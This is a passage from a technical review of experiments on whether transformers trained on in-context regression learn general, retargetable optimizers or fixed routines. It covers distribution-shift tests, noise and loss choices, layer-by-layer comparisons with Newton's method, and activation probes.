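Changing the direction of the inputs avoids the ambiguity about large outputs, because the correct answers keep their usual size. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, used the same architecture and 20-dimensional problems as Garg and colleagues. They trained a transformer only on inputs from a fixed 10-dimensional subspace, then tested it on inputs from the 10 perpendicular dimensions. Least squares works equally well on both subspaces, but the transformer did well on the one it was trained on and failed badly on the other.

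Hill and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of input in varying proportions, and the error rose gradually as the unfamiliar part grew. They compared the network with least squares run on only the familiar part of each input, with the original outputs. The errors did not match, so the unfamiliar part was affecting the network's computation, and the network was not simply ignoring it and doing ordinary regression on the rest.

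One explanation is the network's first operation, which multiplies every input by a learned matrix. Training adjusts this matrix only along directions present in the training data, so it stays close to its random initial values along all others. Even a perfect solver in the later layers would then receive the new inputs in scrambled form. If so, the experiment shows that the network encodes only a narrow range of inputs well, and it reveals less about the algorithm those layers implement.

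However, Hill and colleagues reported very similar results when they restricted the weight vectors instead of the inputs. The training inputs then cover all 20 dimensions, so untrained input weights can't explain the results. But if w always lies in a known 10-dimensional subspace, 10 examples are enough to determine it, while ordinary least squares needs 20. Training therefore favors networks that specialize by ignoring the other 10 dimensions. When Hill and colleagues fitted a linear function to such a network's predictions, the resulting weight vector had an average length of 0.35 inside the training subspace and 0.04 outside it.

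They also scaled the inputs by factors from 0.5 to 10. The error of a transformer trained at one scale grew rapidly as the scale moved outside the training range. Training on a mixture of scales 1, 2 and 3 reduced this error substantially, much as varied training inputs had helped the larger transformers of Zhang and colleagues. Changing the input scale also disrupts gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, so these results are better evidence about the effect of the training data than about the kind of algorithm the transformer learned.

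Hill and colleagues then found, for each prompt, the directions along which the network's internal vectors vary most just before it outputs an answer. On familiar prompts the top two directions were almost the same every time, which they call a spectral signature. They drew a region around the typical signature that should contain 95 percent of familiar prompts. It contained 94 percent of new prompts of the familiar kind, but only 19 percent of prompts from the perpendicular subspace. For a network trained on all 20 dimensions, the corresponding figures were 91 and 93 percent.

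The signature is useful for flagging unfamiliar prompts, but it does not identify the algorithm. The final vectors only have to carry a single number to the readout, and a least-squares solver could also place that number along a fixed direction. Prompts that matched the signature better tended to have lower error (correlation −0.56), but this figure pools familiar and unfamiliar prompts and may mostly reflect the difference between the two groups.

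### How much of the task space training has to cover

Networks sometimes generalize to directions that their training left out. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues drew 10-dimensional unit weight vectors from a cap, the part of a sphere within a given angle of a fixed pole. An angle of 90 degrees covers half the sphere and 180 degrees covers all of it. They trained a 10-layer transformer for each of 12 angles between 15 and 180 degrees and tested each transformer on narrow bands at every distance from the pole.

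Networks trained on caps of less than about 120 degrees did well only inside their own caps. Networks trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, where training had included no weight vectors. Adding noise of variance 0.25 to the outputs raised this threshold to about 135 degrees. Without the added noise, the threshold stayed near 120 degrees in networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers and in problems with as few as 3 dimensions. Similar thresholds appeared in a yes-or-no classification task and in regression on the outputs of a small neural network, although one version of the regression task had a threshold of about 60 degrees.

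Past the switch, the networks performed much like least squares, except that their error did not fall exactly to zero after 10 noiseless examples. Networks trained on small caps beat least squares on short prompts because they could use the approximate location of w learned in training. On long prompts, the network trained on the 15-degree cap did worse than least squares, even for weight vectors like those it was trained on.

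The failures near the opposite pole show that the specialized networks cannot have been running least squares, ridge regression or gradient descent from w = 0. Flipping the sign of every output in a prompt is the same as replacing w with −w, and all three algorithms then flip the sign of their prediction. A network running any of them that did well near one pole would therefore also do well near the other. The specialized networks could still have been running gradient descent from a learned starting point inside the cap, which is closer to some answers than to others. A bounded output cannot explain the failures, because all the weight vectors have the same length and the outputs are equally large throughout the sphere.

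Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, give a mathematical account of one way to cover missing directions. They analyze a single layer of linear attention. Suppose that all the training weight vectors come from one r-dimensional subspace, and let U be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning it. For very long, noiseless prompts, the trained layer's prediction for an input x approaches

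x · (UUᵀw).

The matrix UUᵀ keeps the part of w inside the subspace and removes the rest. If the test vectors come from a subspace tilted by θ from this one, the squared error is r sin²θ. With r = 5, the error is 1.25 at 30 degrees and 5 at 90 degrees, where the layer does no better than always predicting zero.

Suppose that half the training prompts use weight vectors from one subspace and half use vectors from a second subspace perpendicular to it. The layer learns to keep everything in the combined span of the two, so it can handle weight vectors that mix both, although none occurred in training. Kwon and colleagues prove that the error becomes arbitrarily small if the prompts are long enough. However, a single attention layer is an inefficient solver. For r = 5 and no noise, their guarantee of an error below 0.1 requires more than 539 examples.

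A six-layer GPT-2-style network showed the same contrast between one subspace and two, as did networks that learned curves instead of linear functions. A network trained on multiples of a single cosine wave failed on mixtures with other waves, but one trained on multiples of three different waves, one wave per prompt, could fit mixtures of all three.

This explains why networks succeeded when Garg and colleagues trained on all directions and tested on a subspace, but failed when Hill and colleagues did the reverse. It does not fully explain the results on the sphere. Even a 15-degree cap contains vectors that together span all 10 dimensions, yet networks generalized fully only from caps of about 120 degrees. But every vector in a 15-degree cap points almost the same way, so a network gains a lot from relying on that direction. The subspaces in Kwon and colleagues' proof have weight vectors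 spread evenly around zero, so there is no such direction to rely on. Training apparently has to include the missing directions in some combination and also vary them enough that a shortcut no longer helps.

In *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025) prove a more optimistic theorem about a different kind of shift. It shows that a large enough transformer with enough training keeps its accuracy when the test tasks are distributed differently from the training tasks. Their bound depends on the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much more common the test tasks are at test time than in training. If a type of task made up 1 percent of training and makes up the whole test, the part of the bound that reflects imperfect training grows tenfold, though more training can shrink it again. If the test tasks had no chance of occurring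 in training, as in the experiments with missing subspaces, tests outside a cap and widened polynomial coefficients, the divergence is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. It therefore doesn't explain why networks trained on large caps still succeed outside them.

### Why task generality leaves the objective open

A network could pass all of these tests and still implement a fixed routine. The layer that Kwon and colleagues analyze generalizes to weight vectors absent from its training data, but it only takes one gradient step on squared error and projects the result with a stored matrix.

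Most of the tests also use noiseless data, which makes it impossible to tell which loss a network minimizes. Rescaling the outputs or flipping their signs does not help, because the solutions that minimize squared error, absolute error and the largest error all rescale and flip in the same way. The noisy version of the experiment on the sphere could in principle distinguish these losses. With normally distributed noise and long prompts, minimizing absolute error estimates the same weights as least squares, but with about 1.6 times the variance. However, Goddard and colleagues compared the networks' errors across directions and did not use them to identify the loss.

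Failure is equally hard to interpret. Even a network with a retargetable optimizer would fail if it misread unfamiliar inputs or could not output large numbers. Such failures show that the network works on a narrower range of data than textbook regression, but not whether its objective can be replaced.

Tests that add or remove noise address the question most directly, because noise changes which method predicts best. Garg and colleagues trained a network on exact outputs, then gave it prompts with noisy outputs. Ridge regression would have been the best method, but the network's errors stayed close to those of ordinary least squares. They also peaked when the number of examples was near the number of dimensions, where least squares overfits the noise most. Hill and colleagues did the reverse, giving clean prompts to a transformer trained on noisy outputs. It performed like ridge regression,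 and did worse than both least squares and a transformer trained on clean data. Each network kept using the method that suited its training data, and neither had been trained to distinguish noisy prompts from clean ones.

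## Experiments that change the task family or the objective

A network that handles new weight vectors may still work only on prompts built like its training prompts. Researchers have tested for this by giving a trained network a different kind of problem and training one network on several kinds at once. Published experiments approach a change in the objective itself mainly by changing the noise.

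### Regression prompts for a network trained on sequences

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues trained seven-layer transformers to predict each next vector in a sequence, minimizing the squared error. For each sequence they drew a random orthogonal matrix W, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Each vector was W times the one before, plus noise. To predict well, the transformer had to estimate W from the vectors it had already received.

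Von Oswald and colleagues then gave the trained network regression problems. They drew W as before, but made the inputs x independent of each other, set y = Wx, and wrote the pairs out as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. They scored only the predictions of y. With the network's weights unchanged, the error rose over the first few pairs and then fell as the prompt grew longer. They conclude that the algorithm can be repurposed without retraining.

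The error rises at first because the early layers pair each element with its predecessor. In a training sequence every such pair is a valid example of W, but in a regression prompt only about half are, because the network also pairs unrelated elements, such as y₁ with x₂ and y₂ with x₃. When von Oswald and colleagues ran ordinary least squares on all the pairs, including the unrelated ones, they got a similar error curve with the same early rise.

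The spurious pairs leave least squares with an error that more examples do not remove. Least squares multiplies the sum of (target × input) products by the inverse of the sum of (input × input) products. With N valid pairs and about N spurious ones, the first sum is about NW, because the spurious products average out to zero. The second is about 2N times the identity matrix, because both kinds of pair contribute to it. As N grows, the fitted matrix therefore approaches W/2, and the squared error approaches a quarter of what a network would get by always predicting zero.

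So the network transferred to a new kind of problem, but it still minimized the same objective. It fitted every adjacent pair, including those the researchers did not score. Von Oswald and colleagues emphasize that both the data and the loss differ from those in training, but the loss differs only in which predictions count. It is squared error in both cases, and the matrices come from the same distribution.

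They also tried to improve the result by adding trained tokens to the prompt. With the network frozen, they inserted one extra token after each pair and trained only that token's vector on the regression problem, which reduced the error considerably. A second trained token at the start of the prompt helped further, mainly on the early pairs. Training one or two vectors takes little compute compared with training a network, so by the definition that Chan quoted from Shah and colleagues, the network was already capable of the task. But the tokens were trained to reduce squared error, so they changed how the network treated the data without changing the loss. Without any tuning, the network could also learn a second regression problem that followed the first in the same prompt.

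Even on sequences, whether a transformer implements gradient descent depends on the data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, under a certain condition on the data, a transformer trained to predict sequences takes one gradient descent step on a least-squares objective. When the condition doesn't hold, the transformer generally does not perform plain gradient descent on that objective, though it could still perform a preconditioned version.

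### Choosing among trained methods

A network trained on several kinds of regression problem can learn to tell them apart. Bai and colleagues trained one transformer on unlabeled prompts with two levels of noise, σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. The best ridge penalty is proportional to σ², so the noisier prompts need a penalty 25 times as large. The transformer came close to the lowest possible error at both levels. With 20 examples, it did better than ridge regression with any single penalty. Transformers trained at only one level were near-optimal there and noticeably worse at the other.

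This adaptation does not require MLP layers. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) reports on networks of one to seven linear attention layers trained on mixtures of noise levels. When the noise level could fall anywhere in a wide range, these networks clearly outperformed the ridge regression baselines. In a related result, Ma and colleagues prove that a transformer trained on a mixture of easy and hard tasks, such as smooth and rough functions, can reach the best error rate that each new task's difficulty allows.

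Bai and colleagues also trained one transformer to handle both numerical outputs and yes-or-no labels. As in their hand-built design, the type of label determines which loss the transformer uses, so a user could not ask it to fit numerical outputs by minimizing absolute error.

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) looked for the limits of this kind of selection. They trained the same 12-layer architecture as Garg and colleagues on an even mixture of two families of linear functions. In one family all 20 weights were nonzero, and in the other only two were. After 16 examples, the network did about as well on each family as a network trained on that family alone. The networks trained on a single family did badly on the other, so the mixed network had not found one method that suits both.

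The model switched less sharply on functions between the two families. With about four nonzero weights, its predictions differed from those of both specialists, which suggested that it might be able to combine what it had learned. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested this by training a network on a mixture of straight lines and sine waves in one input variable. It fitted either kind well. On sums of a line and a wave, it still gave reasonable predictions if one of the two dominated. If both contributed substantially, its predictions became erratic and bore little relation to the examples.

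A general search over sums of lines and waves would have succeeded on these prompts, since the right sum fits every example exactly. The network's failure is therefore evidence that it was not running such a search, even for the loss it was trained on. A network trained only on lines at least approximated the best-fitting line.

Kwon and colleagues trained on multiples of three fixed cosine waves, so one least-squares fit with three coefficients covers every training function and every mixture. Their success with mixtures therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with this result. If the frequency of the waves varies, no short list of coefficients can cover every function, and fitting a line plus a wave becomes a different problem from fitting either one.

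Yadlowsky and colleagues also trained networks on sine waves whose frequencies averaged 1 and had a roughly 2 in 100 million chance of exceeding 5. The networks did well at common frequencies and much worse at frequencies nearly absent from training. The researchers conclude that in-context learning abilities may depend more on what the training data cover than on any general tendency of the architecture.

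Training produces specialized optimizers because they need fewer examples on the tasks they specialize in. In *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared two transformers on quadratic functions of five variables. One was trained on the full family, in which each function has 21 coefficients. The other was trained on a hidden two-dimensional part of the family, where every function is a weighted sum of the same two quadratics. On new functions from the hidden part, the specialist's squared error after four examples was 0.078, compared with 0.667 for the broadly trained transformer and 0.677 for ridge regression with all 21 coefficients. Ridge regression needed about 20 examples to match the specialist's error after four.

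Shi and colleagues built a transformer by hand to show how a network could exploit a narrow family of functions. It compares the examples with a set of stored reference functions and averages the values of the best matches. The number of reference functions needed for a resolution r grows roughly as r⁻ᵈ, where d is the dimension of the family. At r = 0.1, that is about 100 functions for d = 2 and 10²⁰ for d = 20. The method would be infeasible for the 20-dimensional linear problems of Garg and colleagues, but a narrow family may not require anything that resembles an optimizer. The construction does not establish that the trained specialist worked this way. Two noiseless examples are generally enough to determine a function in the specialist's family, so its error of 0.078 after four examples shows that its method was only approximate.

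### Learning across data sets

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, tried to train a much broader learner, using classification problems instead of regression. They started with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and made new tasks by multiplying all the images by a random matrix and shuffling the ten labels. The matrix scrambles the pixels, so a network cannot rely on what a 7 looks like and has to learn from the labeled examples in the prompt which scrambled images go with which label.

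The result depended on the number of training tasks. With few tasks, the transformer memorized them, and its accuracy did not improve during a prompt. With more, its accuracy did improve during a prompt, but only on tasks from its training set, which Kirsch and colleagues interpret as identifying a familiar task. In their experiments, the network improved on unfamiliar tasks only if it was large enough and had trained on at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks. Goddard and colleagues' networks similarly began to generalize once training covered enough of the sphere.

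The broadly trained networks also worked on other image collections. The table gives each method's accuracy on an image shown after 99 labeled examples, for methods prepared on scrambled MNIST. Random guessing would score 10 percent. Gradient descent here means training an ordinary network on the examples one at a time. VSML is an earlier learned method with helpful symmetries built in.

| Test images | Gradient descent | Transformer of Kirsch and colleagues | VSML |
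|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 70.3 | 73.7 | 79.0 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 50.8 | 62.2 | 68.5 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 37.9 | 53.4 | 54.7 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 14.8 | 19.4 | 24.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10.2 | 14.6 | 17.5 |

The transformer trained on digits did as well on clothing as one trained on clothing. It did poorly on photographs and house numbers, but so did the other methods, because 99 examples are very few for such images. The clothing result is stronger evidence of generality than any of the regression experiments. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) uses the same approach with several smaller data sets from different domains, partly to keep test data out of training.

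Kirsch and colleagues call a learning algorithm general-purpose if it learns on a wide range of tasks. That definition concerns data, and in all of their tasks the network predicts the correct label. Training always minimizes cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes low probability on the right answer. A hospital that considers one kind of mistake five times as bad as another would have no way to specify this in the prompt.

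In classification, someone can make up for this outside the network. Suppose the network gives label A a probability of 0.7 and label B 0.3, and missing a B is five times as bad as missing an A. Choosing A has an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and choosing B has an expected loss of 0.7, so B is the better choice. Here a person has used the network's probabilities to pursue an objective that the network never contained. A regression transformer that outputs a single number gives that person much less to work with.

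### How noise implies a loss

Regression experiments can make a network appear to minimize a different loss by changing the noise in its training data. If p(r) is the probability density of an error of size r, the weight vector that makes the observed outputs most probable minimizes

Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ − w·xᵢ).

Gaussian noise has a density proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), so this sum amounts to squared error. Laplace noise, which produces large errors more often, has a density proportional to exp(−|r|/b), so the sum amounts to absolute error. Student-t noise with two degrees of freedom has even heavier tails, and its penalty is 1.5·log(1 + r²/2), with slope 3r/(2 + r²). The slope is 1 for an error of 1 but only about 0.29 for an error of 10, so a distant outlier affects the fit less than a moderate one.

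For the earlier examples (1, 2), (3, 6) and (2, 30), least squares gives a slope of about 5.7 and absolute error gives 2. A network trained on data with frequent large outliers should predict values close to 2x, since the third point is probably an outlier. It should do so even if its training loss is squared error, because discounting outliers brings its predictions closer to the next output on average. Those predictions would make it look as though the network had replaced squared error with something like absolute error.

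The noise determines how much each example should count, while the training loss determines which summary of the remaining uncertainty the network should output, which is the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. The mean and median coincide when the uncertainty is symmetric, so with Gaussian noise and normally distributed weights, training on absolute error would favor the same predictions as training on squared error. They differ when the noise is lopsided. For example, exponential noise with rate 1 has a mean of 1 and a median of about 0.69, so once the prompt determines w, the best prediction is w·x + 1 for squared error and w·x + 0.69 for absolute error.

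In *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest set of experiments on noise. They trained 12-layer transformers on linear regression with Bernoulli noise (0 or 1), exponential, gamma and Poisson noise, and Student-t noise with two degrees of freedom. The transformers matched or beat least squares, ridge regression and absolute-error regression at most prompt lengths. With exponential noise, they beat all three methods once there were slightly more examples than unknown weights, and with gamma noise they did so at every prompt length. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks adjust the loss they effectively minimize to suit the noise in each prompt.

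Much of this has simpler explanations. As the paper defines them, the first four kinds of noise have nonzero means. Gamma noise, for example, has a mean of 2. The textbook methods in the comparison predict w·x with no constant term, so under gamma noise their predictions are about 2 too low on average, even with the correct w. A transformer trained on this noise can learn to add the constant without switching to a different loss.

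The absolute-error baseline is also weaker than Cao and colleagues suggest when they call it optimal for exponential noise. Exponential noise only raises outputs, so the most probable fit cannot pass above any of the points. If every x is 1 and the outputs are 1, 2 and 9, that fit is w = 1, whereas minimizing absolute error gives w = 2. A transformer could beat the baseline by using the fact that the noise is one-sided.

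Student-t noise is the most interesting case because it is symmetric around zero, so neither explanation applies. The transformer improved with more examples, while least squares and ridge regression did not. Absolute-error regression improved less than the transformer, and only with one of the two solvers that Cao and colleagues used. Both solvers minimize the same sum, so their results must differ because of how they were run, which makes this baseline hard to interpret. The results are still good evidence that the transformer discounts outliers and does not perform least squares.

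The reason for this is less clear, because the paper gives the training loss as absolute error in its description of the noise experiments but as squared error in the general set-up and the conclusion. Absolute error would be the more natural choice, since the average squared error is infinite for any predictor under Student-t noise of this kind. Either way, the experiments do not separate the effect of the noise from that of the training loss.

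They also don't show whether the networks inferred the noise from the prompt. If each network trained and tested on a single kind of noise, it could have learned a fixed method for that noise. The earlier tests by Garg and colleagues and by Hill and colleagues suggest a fixed method, since their networks kept using the one that suited their training noise when the noise changed. Bai and colleagues' network did adjust to the prompt, but it had trained on both noise levels.

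A network can also appear robust to outliers because it responds weakly to extreme values. *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) gave a trained transformer prompts with up to 16 outliers of magnitude up to 100. The transformer was more stable than the textbook baselines, especially when the outliers were large. Cao and colleagues object that the paper measured only squared error, which unfairly favors a network trained on squared error over some of the baselines. The experiments of Naim and colleagues suggest a different concern, because their networks responded less than proportionally to outputs far outside the training range. A network with that limitation would also be barely affected by an outlier of 100, even if it had no method for dealing with outliers.

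### Inferring the noise and receiving an objective

Even a network that could infer the noise perfectly from any prompt would give only one answer per prompt, because the examples determine what it infers and its training loss determines how it uses that inference. A retargetable network would have to give a different answer for each requested loss, as in the earlier case of the outputs 0, 0 and 9, even when the examples and what it infers from them stay the same.

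A non-exhaustive literature search found no regression transformer trained to take its loss from the prompt, but two lines of work let the prompt specify other parts of the problem. In *In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance*, Lin, Bharti and Lee (2025) gave transformers a description of a finite set of candidate functions, followed by examples from one of them. The transformers were considerably more accurate with the description than without it, and they could handle sets of candidates that had not appeared in training. The prompt thus controls which functions the network considers, but the goal is always to find one that agrees with the examples.

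*Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference* (2024) presents the Amortized Conditioning Engine, a transformer that accepts a prior, a statement of which parameter values are likely before any data arrive. In ridge regression the prior determines the penalty λ, so supplying a prior amounts to supplying part of the objective at run time. It does not change the loss assigned to a given error. The method is limited to smooth, independent priors over a few parameters, and according to the paper, its predictions become unreliable on data unlike those in training.

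### A test with the loss in the prompt

The missing experiment could be run with existing methods. Each prompt would contain noisy examples and a description of a loss ℓ(r), such as its values at r = −10, −9, …, 10. A description is better than an arbitrary symbol for each loss, because a symbol that never appeared in training would carry no information about its loss.

A good training target is the prediction made by the weight vector that minimizes the specified loss on the prompt's own examples. Using the specified loss to score predictions of the next output would be worse, because the network could make one ordinary fit and then add a correction. With exponential noise and long prompts, it would only need to add 1 for squared error and 0.69 for absolute error. The researcher should also choose the loss independently of the noise, so that the network cannot guess one from the other.

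Several controls would show whether the network uses the description as intended:

- The same examples with different losses should give different answers, each close to the correct minimum.
- Multiplying every listed penalty by five should leave the answer unchanged, because the same weights still minimize the sum.
- A network trained on the same data without the description would show how much the examples reveal by themselves.
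- A blend of the answers for the trained losses, with proportions that may depend on the prompt, would show how far a network could get without minimizing anything new.

The decisive test uses a loss that was absent from training. Suppose training covers squared error, absolute error and Huber losses, all of which treat positive and negative errors alike. The test loss is a version of absolute error that penalizes predictions three times as much for being too low as for being too high. For the outputs −10, −3, −2, −1 and 0, with every x equal to 1, the trained losses all give answers between the mean, −3.2, and the median, −2. The new loss gives −1, which is not a weighted average of those answers. A gradient step on the new loss differs only in the penalty, so a network that can swap in a new penalty should find this answer, while one that has a separate routine for each trained loss should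 not.

Success would show that training can produce a replaceable objective when the task rewards one, but not that ordinary regression transformers contain one, since their training has no such reward. A researcher could test an ordinary network by adapting the prompt tuning of von Oswald and colleagues. They would freeze a transformer trained on squared error, then train one or two extra tokens to make it give absolute-error answers. Applying the same tuning to a network with random weights would show how much of any success came from the tokens alone.

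This could not work in the hand-built network of linear attention layers. Its layers treat every token as an example, so an added token would be one more point in the least-squares fit. A trained transformer with softmax attention and MLPs has the nonlinear components that an absolute-error fit requires, but whether a few tokens could make it perform such a fit is an open question.

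## What internal analysis of regression transformers shows

Testing a network's outputs gives only indirect evidence about whether it has a component where a different loss could be substituted. Researchers have also examined the internals of regression transformers by comparing trained weights with weights constructed by hand, tracking predictions from layer to layer, and decoding and editing activations.

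### Comparing trained and handmade weights

Von Oswald and colleagues' first paper still reports the most detailed match between a trained network and a known algorithm. They trained a single layer of linear self-attention on problems with 10 input variables and compared it with their handmade layer, which takes one gradient step on squared error. The two layers gave nearly the same predictions on 10,000 test problems. Their sensitivities (how much a prediction changes with each entry of the new input) also agreed. Because the predictions are linear in the new input, these sensitivities are the weights of the function that each layer has fitted.

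Von Oswald and colleagues warned that despite this agreement "the underlying algorithms could still be different", so they also compared the layers' weights. To do this, they had to correct for differences of scale that don't affect the output. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 1 and then by 6 gives the same output as one that multiplies by 6 and then by 1, but averaging their weights gives a network that multiplies by 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25 instead of 6. After this correction, they averaged the trained and handmade weights, and the resulting layer had the same loss as the originals. The trained layer also matched gradient descent on larger inputs and when they applied it repeatedly with slightly damped updates.

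The trained layer has essentially the same weights as the handmade one, so it is also a fixed routine that cannot be retargeted. But the architecture guaranteed this before training, because linear attention alone cannot perform gradient descent on absolute error.

The evidence gets weaker as the networks get deeper. When von Oswald and colleagues trained one layer and applied it twice, it matched GD++, their variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs, and the trained and handmade weights could still be averaged without raising the loss. A network of five layers with separate weights also gave almost the same predictions as GD++ after they tuned two numbers per layer to improve the fit, but averaging the weights raised the loss. The claim about five layers therefore rests on predictions and sensitivities, which they had called insufficient evidence for one layer. Adding softmax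 and normalization, as in a standard transformer, made the match worse.

They also trained a two-layer network on prompts with x and y in separate tokens. Shortly before its loss fell to the level reached by one step of gradient descent, the first layer's output at each token became highly sensitive to the next token only. This suggests that the first layer copies each y into its x's token and the second layer performs the gradient step. Most of what the first layer learned would be useful for any loss, since every regression method has to pair inputs with outputs.

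Vladarean, Zhang and Sra (2026), in *On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers*, extended the one-layer result to sequences. In their data, a hidden state changes over time according to a fixed matrix plus noise, and the network receives one noisy number at each step. They proved that if the layer predicts each number from the one before, the best weights take one gradient step on squared error. With longer windows of past numbers, the trained weights resembled a generalization of preconditioned conjugate gradient, a faster method for least-squares problems. The algorithm varies with how much of the past the layer uses, but the loss is squared error in each case.

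### Matching layers to steps of an algorithm

Comparing weights is impractical for a full-sized regression transformer, so Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared predictions at each layer. They used the same 20-dimensional problems and 12-layer architecture as Garg and colleagues. They froze the trained network and fitted a new readout to every layer. For each layer, they then looked for the number of steps after which a textbook method's errors were most similar to the layer's.

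The best match was Newton's method for inverting a matrix. Write S for XᵀX. The method starts from a rough guess M at the inverse of S and repeatedly replaces it with

M′ = 2M − MSM.

Multiplying M by Xᵀy then gives an estimate of the weights. The table shows a problem with one weight and S = 4, where the inverse is 0.25 and the first guess at it is 0.1. Each gradient step removes 40 percent of the remaining error, and the last column gives the number of gradient steps needed to reach the same estimate of w.

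| Newton iterations | M | Error left in w | Equivalent gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 60% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 36% | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2176 | 13% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.2458 | 1.7% | 8 |
| 4 | 0.2499 | 0.03% | 16 |

Each additional Newton iteration doubles the number of gradient descent steps needed to match the result. Fu and colleagues found that from layer 3 to layer 9 of the transformer, each layer added about three Newton iterations, which multiplies the equivalent number of gradient steps by eight. Some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. When the inputs varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others, with the directions chosen afresh for each prompt, the transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to do the same.

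These results rule out the idea that each layer takes one plain gradient step, but they do not show that the transformer uses Newton's method specifically. The layers' progress matched BFGS, another method that uses the curvature of the loss, as closely as it matched Newton's method, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. They also acknowledge later work in which a variant of gradient descent mimics Newton's method. Their proof that a transformer can run Newton's method requires k + 8 layers for k iterations. A 12-layer network built this way would run only four iterations, so the proof does not describe the trained network.

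In the one-weight example, Newton's method passes through estimates that gradient descent also reaches. The same is true with many weights if the first guess is a multiple of the identity matrix. Matching the estimates layer by layer therefore shows how fast the network converges, but much less about how it computes each estimate.

Agreement in Fu and colleagues' comparison, however close, cannot show whether the loss is replaceable, because they always trained and tested on squared error. Two programs could both run gradient descent, one with squared error built in and one that accepts any loss and has been given squared error. On the earlier examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), with a learning rate of 0.1, both go from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.875, and they would agree at every later step and on every data set. They differ only if someone supplies another loss. Given absolute error, the general program's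 first step would go to 0.15, while the fixed program's would still go to 0.5.

If the network does run something like Newton's method, though, that is mild evidence for a fixed routine. For a general loss with penalty ℓ, a Newton step is

w′ = w − (Σᵢ ℓ″(rᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σᵢ ℓ′(rᵢ) xᵢ,

where rᵢ is the error on example i, and ℓ″ is the rate at which ℓ′ changes. For ℓ(r) = r²/2, ℓ″ is always 1, so the matrix to invert is just XᵀX. It depends only on the inputs, and the network can refine one inverse from layer to layer. For most other losses, the matrix changes whenever w does. For absolute error, ℓ″ is zero almost everywhere, and there is nothing to invert. A network that spends its layers inverting XᵀX is using a shortcut special to squared error. The inverse could still help to rescale gradient steps on another loss, but it would not minimize that loss.

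### What probes find in the activations

A probe is a small model trained to recover some quantity from a network's activations. Akyürek and colleagues froze the parameters of a transformer trained on four-dimensional regression, then trained probes to recover the vector Xᵀy and the least-squares weights. The probes recovered Xᵀy well from about layer 7 and the weights from about layer 12, the order in which one would compute them. Small nonlinear probes worked better than linear ones, so the network does not store either quantity as plainly as the handmade constructions do.

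A flexible probe might do some of the computation itself. To check for this, Akyürek and colleagues trained a control transformer on prompts that all used the same weight vector, so it didn't need to infer the vector from each prompt. Probes on the control network were significantly worse at recovering quantities such as Xᵀy. The main network therefore seems to have computed something that the control network had not.

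Recovering a quantity with a probe does not show that the network uses it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) illustrates this with birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B and with a second, smaller transformer. Linear probes fitted by ordinary least squares tended to find directions in the activations that predicted the quantity well, but editing the activations along those directions did not change the output as expected. Adding a ridge penalty to the probe reduced the problem. Neither model was a regression transformer, and the more successful probes of Akyürek and colleagues were nonlinear. However, Akyürek and colleagues did not edit what those probes found to test whether later layers relied on it.

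Even with such edits, the two quantities would not show whether the loss can be replaced. Gradient descent, Newton's method and the closed-form solution all use Xᵀy and arrive at or near the least-squares weights. A general optimizer set to squared error would also compute Xᵀy, as its first gradient.

Neither quantity is the objective, which is the total squared error of a candidate w, and none of these methods has to compute it. A gradient step uses the individual errors, and the closed form uses XᵀX and Xᵀy. Akyürek and colleagues did not probe for the total squared error. Finding it in the activations would suggest that the network scores candidates, as the 2019 definition of an optimizer describes.

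### Different networks, different solutions

An analysis of one network may not apply to another with the same architecture and training. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues altered a few examples in a prompt to make a network give a wrong answer they had chosen. They then gave the altered prompt to other networks and to textbook methods. They reasoned that two models that run the same algorithm should make the same mistakes.

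Prompts designed to mislead one transformer usually also misled others when the models had three or six layers, even if they had started training from different random weights. This happened less often as transformers got larger, although the larger ones were equally accurate on ordinary prompts. Prompts designed to mislead one step of gradient descent made standard transformers less accurate but did not produce the intended wrong answer. On prompts designed to mislead ordinary least squares, some transformers gave answers similar to those of least squares, but the two disagreed much more on prompts designed to mislead a transformer.

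Anwar and colleagues take this as a sign that larger transformers may learn different algorithms from one another and from the textbook methods. They acknowledge that their evidence is not mechanistic and that the networks might implement the same algorithm in different ways. Small numerical flaws could be enough to make such networks behave differently. For instance, Liu and colleagues found that softmax attention multiplies imprecisely, so two networks could both run gradient descent but make their largest multiplication errors on different prompts.

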